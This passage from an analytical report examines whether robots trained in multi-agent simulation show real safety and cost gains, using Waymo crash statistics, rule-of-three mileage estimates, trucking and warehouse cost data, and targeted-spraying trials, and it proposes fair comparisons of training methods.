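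There is also a more basic reason to expect few such systems. If a robot works alone in a field, other agents contribute nothing to the sim-to-real gap, so training against opponents cannot narrow it. The gap comes instead from errors in simulating soil, plants and sensors. Self-play produces more varied opponents as the policy improves, but it doesn't correct those errors.

Training an irrigation policy on many years of realistic weather addresses the farmer's problem more directly than training it against a simulated opponent that picks the most harmful weather. Suppose irrigation equipment costs $20 per hectare a year, and without it a drought every tenth year would destroy $100 of crop per hectare. Going without the equipment then costs $10 per hectare a year on average. A policy trained against an opponent that always picks drought would have the farmer spend $20 every year. That is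 twice the average cost of going without, though it might suit a farmer who could not survive one bad harvest.

Joint training makes more sense where a farm has other decision-makers. For example, a harvester has to meet the truck that collects its grain, and neighbours may draw water from the same well. Weeds and pests also adapt to treatment, but they do so by evolving over years. A simulator would have to model that evolution correctly before a policy could learn anything useful from training against simulated weeds or pests.

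## What it takes to show a safety gain

Developers often argue that a machine will be safe because it has already handled many dangerous situations in simulation. This argument has five steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| In training, the policy met the dangers it will meet in use | A record of real dangers in the place of use, and how often each occurs |
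| It handles them in the simulator | Closed-loop tests with situations and partners left out of training |
| It will handle them in reality | The same measurements on the real machine |
| It will not create new dangers | Field records that include unusual failures and other people's reactions |
| Harm will therefore fall | Injury rates against a fair human baseline, and the total amount of use |

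Most results in earlier sections bear only on the second step. For example, the lower crash rate of drones after league play comes from simulated races. The last step requires records of actual harm, which take a very long time to collect because serious harm is rare.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

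e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

The latest official US rate is an estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. By what statisticians call the rule of three, showing a lower rate would take about 294 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the current rate.

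A full year is a better baseline than the first half, because the fatality rate is usually higher in the second half. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the rate at 1.05 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in each of the first two quarters of 2025, 1.15 in each of the last two, and 1.10 for the year. At the full-year rate, the requirement is 273 million miles. The often-quoted figure of 250 million matches the 2024 rate of 1.19.

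Less severe crashes are more common, so they show much sooner whether a system is safer. The last three human-driver crash rates below are the ones Waymo uses for the cities where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death (whole US, 2025) | 0.011 | 273 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
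| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Using minor crashes to estimate deaths assumes that a drop in one means a drop in the other, which may not be true. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suggested robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes in other cars because fewer passengers will wear seat belts.

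The death-free test is also hard to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. Once deaths occur, the fleet needs many more miles to show that it is safer. Over 1.8 billion miles, human drivers would average 20 deaths and this fleet 10, giving about an 80% chance of showing the difference. If the fleet's true rate were only 20% below the human one, it would need about 13 billion miles for the same chance. These figures fit Philip Koopman's estimate of about 2 billion miles, which Zipper quotes. They also fit a 2016 RAND Corporation study that put the requirement between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles. Koopman is at Carnegie Mellon University.

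Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the table. But its cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, though Zipper says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes over that distance implies a higher death rate per mile than the average American driver's.

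Two events are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so they are weak evidence either way. Raifman's comparison also counts miles inconsistently. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes the miles driven by both cars, while his calculation includes only the robotaxi's. Waymo gives an average of 1.8 vehicles per police-reported crash, so the mismatch could be large. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

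### Waymo's crash record

The record is much stronger for injuries. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are derived from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
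|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts include crashes caused by other drivers and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the human baseline.

Waymo's researchers built that baseline from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The baseline does not adjust for time of day.

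Waymo's own staff did this analysis and have published the method in peer-reviewed articles, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo also releases its mileage and crash lists so that others can repeat the calculation. An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that the results would be more credible from someone else, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton".

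Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68–89%).

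These results depend on subjective judgements about 372 driverless Waymo incidents. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human one, but it would compare every Waymo incident, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they excluded. Some mistakes are likely, since 16% of the incidents they excluded across all companies showed signs of police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded incidents would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

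The choice of human baseline matters more in some cities than others. In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The IIHS figure averages the whole urban area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's weighted figure is closer to an estimate of how people would do on the same streets, but it relies on a model of local risk. A deliberately harsh test is to compare Waymo's own overall injury rate (0.67) with the IIHS rate for human drivers (1.49). Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower.

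Other companies offer no such evidence. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable driverless crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo's competitors still do not share their mileage, and federal rules do not require them to.

### What critics still dispute

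Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's safety gain. About half of its cars in the IIHS sample had no one inside when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk of injury, an objection Koopman also raises in Zipper's article. But crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. An empty car can also injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

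Software updates are a more serious problem, because a long driving record mixes many versions of the software. Koopman suggests restarting the count after each major update. Waymo has recently driven about 16 million miles a month, so six months would give about 96 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 360 injury crashes, enough for a comparison, but only about one death.

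The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for asking whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, but a low standard for a machine that could be compared with a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues note that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

Crash rates can miss new dangers too. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions in San Francisco. If they had held up an ambulance, the delay would not appear in any of the tables above. Zipper also describes a pedestrian whom a human driver knocked into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet, which a human driver probably would not have done.

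Reactions by other drivers are easier to measure. If Waymo's cars braked in ways that surprised people, more drivers would run into them from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 40% fewer of these crashes than for human drivers, but the interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. This result is much weaker than the one for crashes as a whole.

Safer driving per mile reduces total harm only if the miles driven do not grow too much. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, robotaxis would cancel the gain by driving five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. If they replaced 5% of human driving at that rate, total traffic would be only 20% higher. Waymo's claim that total traffic would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its 80% reduction in crashes is therefore wrong in general. Still, robotaxis seem unlikely to drive five miles for each one they replace, even if half their miles are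 empty.

### Why the record does not vindicate multi-agent training

None of this shows that simulated training among other agents made Waymo's cars safer, since Waymo does not explain what controls the traffic in its simulator. Part of the gain could come from the separate layer that checks each planned path, from the cars' lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, or from the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. Waymo calls the combination of sensors indispensable, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims should include information about the remote help.

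A controlled comparison of training methods, like the one proposed earlier for Xiaomi's fleet, would be very slow if it used injuries as the outcome. At Waymo's current injury rate, each version of the software would have to drive more than 500 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a further 20% reduction. A road comparison would therefore have to use more frequent events, such as hard braking, and researchers would first have to show that those events predict injuries.

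### Human error and simulated miles

In a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to a driver in 94% of cases, according to a 2015 NHTSA summary. The critical reason is usually the last failure in the chain of events and, according to the summary, not necessarily the cause of the crash. For example, it would be assigned to a driver who brakes too late on a badly lit, poorly designed road, although better lighting might also have prevented the crash. The claim that automation could eliminate 94% of crashes because human error causes them is therefore a misreading of the survey.

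Removing the driver does not eliminate every error that drivers make. The IIHS estimated in 2020 that perceiving better than human drivers and never being drowsy or drunk would prevent only about a third of crashes. Many of the rest involve choices such as speeding, which a machine avoids only if its designers put safety ahead of a quick journey. Machines also make mistakes of their own. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or hand over control would be routine for people.

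Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Injury crashes involving no other vehicle fell by 97%, from an expected 72 to 2, and those between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Even a perfect driver cannot always avoid being hit by another driver, and rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. They make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

Simulated miles cannot replace road miles in the rule of three, because they put an upper limit only on the crash rate inside the simulator. Waymo does combine the two when it credits its software with the experience of "hundreds of human lifetimes of driving". That is a fair description of how much practice the software has had, since the road miles alone come to over 300 lifetimes of 800,000 miles each.

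If a car drives a billion simulated miles without a death, its simulated death rate is below 3 per billion miles. But if a fault that the simulator leaves out kills someone every 50 million miles on the road, the real rate is at least 20 per billion, and another trillion simulated miles would not reveal the fault. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents was also measured in simulation, so it doesn't show how safe the system would be on the road.

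### Injuries in warehouses and on farms

Evidence on whether warehouse robots reduce injuries is mixed. Amazon reported that injury rates in 2022 were 15–18% lower at its robotic sites than at its other sites. But the news organisation Reveal analysed internal Amazon records from 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injury rates were about 50% higher at the robotic sites. A later academic study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and a colleague found fewer severe injuries at robotic sites but more minor ones. This may be because robots take over walking and heavy transport, while the remaining workers repeat the same movements faster.

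The sites differ in age, products and work targets as well as robots, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the robots' effect. The choice of denominator matters too. US regulators calculate

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is roughly a year's work for 100 people. Suppose a conventional warehouse has a rate of 6 and ships 10 packages per hour worked, while a robotic one has a rate of 7 and ships 20. Injuries per million packages fall from 3 to 1.75, so the company can report a 42% improvement. Each worker nevertheless faces a higher risk per hour.

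None of these comparisons involves robots known to have learned in multi-agent simulation. To test a policy learned that way, an operator could introduce it at randomly chosen sites, keep the work targets the same, and have an outside body compare injuries per hour.

No public injury rate appears to exist for autonomous farm machines. US agriculture, forestry and fishing together have roughly 20 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers a year. By the rule of three, showing a lower rate would take about 15,000 worker-years without a death, or 30 years for a fleet of 500 machines that each replaced one full-time worker. Minor injuries would provide evidence sooner, but only if farms recorded them along with the machines' hours.

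A driverless tractor has nobody on board to be hurt if it overturns. This benefit does not depend on how its policy learned, and a remote-controlled tractor would have it too. People who walk nearby or climb onto the machine to clear a blockage are still at risk, and they are hard to simulate.

### When simulation can support a safety case

Simulation still has a legitimate part in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is most useful for dangers that are too rare or too risky to test on a road. The developer divides driving into types of encounter and estimates

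crash rate = Σ eᵢpᵢ,

where eᵢ is how often encounter i happens per million miles and pᵢ is the probability that it ends in a crash. Simulation can estimate pᵢ, provided that tests on real vehicles have shown the model to be accurate for that kind of encounter. The frequencies eᵢ have to come from real traffic.

For example, suppose that per million miles a car makes 500 turns across oncoming traffic, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crash, and meets 40 pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, each with a 1 in 200 chance. The predicted rate is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 crashes per million miles. If the car actually meets 80 such pedestrians, the rate rises to 0.5, even though the simulator gave the right crash probability for each type of encounter. A simulator that only ranks policies in the right order cannot supply these rates.

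The developer should then publish the prediction before deployment and check it against real events. In the example, the developer would predict 6 crashes in 20 million miles. Five would be consistent with that, but 13 or more would occur less than 1% of the time if the prediction were correct. The developer should also check each type of crash separately, because an overestimate for turning cars could hide an underestimate for pedestrians.

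Waymo built simulations of real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software handles dangers that kill people. But a sample of human crashes cannot reveal situations that are easy for people and hard for the software, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

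After deployment, Waymo uses its road record to check its safety case. It could make that check stricter by publishing the rate it expects for each type of crash before it enters each new city. Comparing those rates with the actual ones would test the simulator as well as the car.

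## What it takes to show a cost saving

Training a policy by self-play can be very cheap. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost of simulated driving in Gigaflow at under $5 per million km, at public cloud rates. A full training run of 1.6 billion km would therefore cost less than $8,000, about as much as running a human-driven American truck for 3,400 miles.

That price covers only computing, not the engineers who built the simulator or what a real vehicle needs, such as sensors, validation, insurance, remote staff and repairs. If 200 trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year, $8,000 of training would add 0.04 cents per mile in the first year, so even free training would save almost nothing. Multi-agent training can lower operating costs noticeably only if it produces a policy that finishes more jobs or needs less human help.

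### Cost per completed task

A simple account of operating costs is

cost per completed task = (equipment + energy + maintenance + supervision + integration + failures) / completed tasks,

with everything measured over the same period. Integration means fitting the machine into the site's software and working routines. Failures include damage, delays and the time people spend putting things right.

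The hypothetical delivery robot from the first section completed 98% of its runs in simulation and 81% in a real building. Suppose it costs $18 an hour, not counting failures, and starts 15 deliveries an hour, while a worker costs $30 an hour and makes 20. Each attempt then costs $1.20 for the robot and $1.50 for the worker. But whenever the robot fails, a worker spends ten minutes bringing it and the parcel back, which costs $5.

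| | Worker | Robot at its simulated success rate (98%) | Robot in the building (81%) | Robot trained alone, in the building (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost before failures | $30 | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Hourly cost of failures | None | $1.50 | $14.25 | $15 |
| Deliveries completed per hour | 20 | 14.7 | 12.15 | 12 |
| Cost per completed delivery | $1.50 | $1.33 | $2.65 | $2.75 |

The robot would be cheaper than the worker at its simulated success rate, but in the building it costs 77% more. It would have to complete just over 95% of its deliveries to break even.

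The last two columns show that training among other agents saves 10 cents per delivery, or about $4,650 a year for a robot that works 4,000 hours. A year's savings from two such robots would cover the computing for a training run as large as Gigaflow's. The training is therefore worth its cost, even though the robot is not. Nearly all published savings come from comparing a machine with a person or an older machine, so they cannot show what the training contributed.

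### Driverless freight

Trucking has a good public baseline. ATRI, the US trucking industry's research institute, puts the average cost of operating a truck in 2025 at $2.336 per mile, or $1.854 without fuel (ATRI, 2026). Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) puts driver wages and benefits at $1.028 per mile, or 44% of the total. FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* gives costs of $2.23 per mile in the South-Central states, the cheapest region, and $2.52 in the Northeast. A company that operates only in the South-Central states would seem to save 4.5% just by comparing itself with the national average.

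McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* forecasts that autonomy could cut trucking costs by 42% on routes longer than 1,500 miles. On ATRI's averages, that would save 98 cents per mile, almost the entire cost of the driver. McKinsey includes the cost of the extra hardware, the control centre and the backup brakes and steering, but expects savings on driver pay, fuel and repairs to outweigh it, partly because drivers earn more for nights away from home. The forecast also depends on hardware, remote operations and maintenance becoming much cheaper. On routes under 100 miles, McKinsey expects driverless trucks to be unprofitable, because swapping trailers at a transfer hub costs the same however short the trip.

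Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) predicts that autonomous trucks in the US will become cheaper per mile than human-driven ones in 2028. *Autonomous Trucks Could Beat Human-Driven Ones on Costs by 2028* (Onat, 2026) reports the bank's estimates for autonomous trucks as $8.56 per mile in 2025 and $2.03 by 2035. The 2025 estimate is 3.7 times ATRI's average for that year and the 2035 estimate is 13% below that average, but Goldman Sachs and ATRI may not count the same costs. Onat lists fuel, insurance, maintenance, financing and depreciation of the technology, but not remote staff or transfer hubs.

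Company results are less encouraging so far. Aurora, which hauls freight with autonomous trucks in the southern US, reported revenue of $1 million for the first three months of 2026 in its unaudited *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Providing the service cost $6 million, and research and development cost another $195 million. Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives revenue of $2 million and a service cost of $7 million for the next quarter. Across the two quarters, these rounded figures show that Aurora spent about $4 on the service for every dollar it earned, excluding research and development. Its fleet is small and has high start-up costs, so the ratio is a poor guide to what a large fleet would cost. But a customer could save money while the service runs at a loss, with Aurora's investors paying the difference.

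Many of Aurora's "driverless" trucks have also had someone on board. The company began commercial driverless runs in May 2025, but a couple of weeks later the truck maker Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). A truck with an observer does not save the cost of a person in the cab. Aurora planned to run a new fleet, built by another manufacturer, without observers, and first used that fleet's hardware commercially in late July 2026.

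Aurora's target prices give a better idea of what a customer might save. The Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026) reports in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* that Aurora wants more than $0.85 per mile for the driving system and related services, with the customer buying and managing the truck. At that price, replacing a driver who costs $1.028 per mile would save at most 18 cents per mile, or about 8% of ATRI's total. A truck that runs day and night could save more, because its owner spreads fixed costs over more miles. Aurora says the trucks it runs for one customer already average over 4,000 miles a week. But fuel, tyre and repair costs rise with distance, so doubling the mileage doesn't halve the cost per mile.

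Another company, Bot Auto, says that its trucks are already cheaper than a human driver on the route from Houston to Dallas, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). The claim covers only one route, and checking it would require Bot Auto's full costs, including remote help and empty return trips.

None of these figures isolates the effect of multi-agent training. Aurora expects its new hardware kit to cut hardware costs by more than half, but that saving would not depend on how the software learned to drive. PlusAI uses self-play and says it can simulate millions of miles in an hour on one graphics card, but it gives no cost per mile for its trucks.

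### Warehouse automation

In warehouses, the number of completed tasks can matter more than how well the robots work. The US grocer Kroger partnered with Ocado, a British online supermarket and technology group, in 2018 to fill online orders from automated warehouses. In November 2025, Kroger announced that it would close three of them and take a charge of about $2.6 billion (Mistry, Reuters, *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*). Chain Store Age reports that the charge reflects the closures and the automated network's disappointing finances, and that Kroger is paying Ocado $350 million.

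Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that the warehouses were too far from cities. They received too few orders to pay for the technology, and vans had to drive a long way to deliver them. Suppose a site has fixed costs of $400,000 a week. That is $8 per order with 50,000 orders a week and $20 with 20,000, even if every robot works perfectly, so a better control policy could do little to fix the problem.

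The $2.6 billion is a company result, but it is largely a reduction in the recorded value of assets, so it does not measure the cost of filling an order. Kroger also expects its new plan to add about $400 million to its online operating profit in 2026, according to The Packer's *Kroger Aims to Increase E-Commerce Profitability by $400M*. That plan combines the closures with wider use of outside delivery companies, so the forecast does not measure what automation cost either. Kroger intends to keep automated warehouses where demand is dense.

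Gains in robot performance must be converted into costs before they can show a saving. If robot travel makes up a fifth of the cost of handling an order, the 10% cut in travel time that Amazon expects from DeepFleet would lower the cost per order by 2%. The 17% rise in picking rate that Krnjaic and colleagues found in one simulated warehouse would lower labour cost per item by about 15%, but only if real workers followed the plan as the simulated ones did.

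### Targeted spraying and driverless tractors

Farming has the best independent measurements, though they are of a machine that someone still drives. A targeted sprayer uses cameras to find weeds and opens only the nozzles above them, whereas a conventional "broadcast" sprayer treats the whole field. John Deere's See & Spray used about 50% less herbicide mix than broadcast spraying in 2025, according to the Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network. Deere states in footnotes that "savings" refers only to the volume of spray, not other costs, and that it sponsored the research behind its claims of higher yields.

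University trials of targeted sprayers report a wide range of savings. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) covers five soybean fields totalling 415 acres, where the saving depended mostly on how weedy the field was initially. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* compares targeted and broadcast spraying under several herbicide programmes, and Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* makes the same comparison on land without a crop. The seed company Beck's tested See & Spray on soybeans, and Koenig Equipment's *Practical Farm Research* (2025) reports the results.

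| Trial | Fields | Saving compared with broadcast spraying |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa State University Extension | Soybean | 44–91% of herbicide, worth $15.70 per acre on average |
| Kansas State University | Soybean and corn | $50 per acre in soybean, $17.41 in corn |
| Montana State University | Fallow | $43.50–45.50 per acre over the 2025 season |
| Beck's | Soybean | $2.21 per acre, with 90–91% of the field still sprayed |

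Most of these figures cover only herbicide, not the whole cost of spraying. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Deere charges $5 for each acre of crop that the machine leaves unsprayed. If Iowa's farmers had paid that fee on 76% of their land, to match the average share of herbicide saved, their saving would have fallen from $15.70 to $11.90 per acre. If the equipment also cost $20,000 a year, a farm with 2,000 acres would keep $1.90 per acre and one with 10,000 acres would keep $9.90. At Beck's saving of $2.21 per acre, the smaller farm would lose money and the larger one would about break even.

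A trial that ends at harvest would leave out much of the cost that missed weeds can cause later. In Kansas, spraying only the detected weeds was the cheapest programme, but it controlled weeds less well than programmes that also used longer-lasting herbicides across the field. Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology* estimates that growers could save 13–80% of their herbicide costs. But improper use could increase pigweed by 280% a year, costing the state's growers more than $60 million annually in extra spraying or herbicide resistance.

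These savings come from recognising weeds in images and controlling each nozzle separately. Nothing in the trials suggests that the system was trained alongside other agents.

Driverless tractors have a weaker record. Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up, sold an electric tractor as "driver optional". An Idaho dealer, Burks Tractor, bought ten for more than $750,000 and later sued. According to its complaint, quoted by Pleasanton Weekly, Monarch's sales team admitted that the tractors had limited autonomy and could not drive themselves indoors. Two dealers in Washington state filed similar lawsuits in December 2025. One alleged that after more than two years the tractors still could not operate autonomously as promised. These are allegations, not court findings. Precision Farming Dealer (2026) reports that Monarch laid off nearly all its employees in autumn 2025 and left its headquarters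 early the next year.

If the dealers are right, buyers paid about $75,000 per tractor and still needed drivers. Earlier, NVIDIA's *Cheers to AI* reported that a vineyard trial of Monarch's tractors, begun in 2021, saved over $2,600 a year in energy compared with a diesel tractor. That comparison doesn't show a saving from autonomy, because an electric tractor with a driver could have saved the same amount.

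### A fair comparison of training methods

To separate these effects, write C(h, π) for the cost per completed task with hardware h and policy π. The total saving compared with a worker is then

C(worker) − C(h_new, π_joint) = [C(worker) − C(h_old, π_alone)] + [C(h_old, π_alone) − C(h_new, π_alone)] + [C(h_new, π_alone) − C(h_new, π_joint)].

The three brackets give the savings from automation in general, better hardware and training among other agents. Suppose new hardware cuts the delivery robot's hourly cost before failures from $18 to $9. Automation with the old hardware adds $1.25 to the cost of each delivery. The new hardware then cuts 75 cents and joint training another 9 cents, bringing the robot's cost per delivery to $1.91. A company that changed the hardware and the policy together could advertise an improvement of 84 cents, even though only 9 cents came from the training.

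A fair test would measure the last bracket directly. An operator would load two policies onto the same robots at the same sites, one trained among other learning agents and the other trained alone, with the rest of the training matched as described in the first section. Both would use the same safety layer and conventional controller. The operator would run them in randomly ordered blocks of several weeks and exclude data from the first days of each block, because workers need time to adjust to the robots' changed behaviour. Staff who record failures shouldn't know which policy is running.

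The accounts would have to include every job assigned to the robots, even those a supervisor reassigned to a person. Otherwise a policy could look cheap because people took over the hard deliveries. The accounts should also cover minutes of human help, damage, extra validation and delays to other work, such as those caused by a blocked aisle. The Kansas trials are a useful model because they measured weed control alongside cost, so a cheap treatment that controlled weeds poorly could not pass as a saving.

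Even a worthwhile saving could take a long time to detect. The 10-cent saving in the first example is 3.5% of the cost of a delivery. If weekly costs varied by 5% (one standard deviation), an operator would need about 32 weeks with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial across four similar buildings could finish in 16 weeks, but a full year would be better because it would include the busiest season. Robots get in one another's way most often then, so training among other agents ought to help most.
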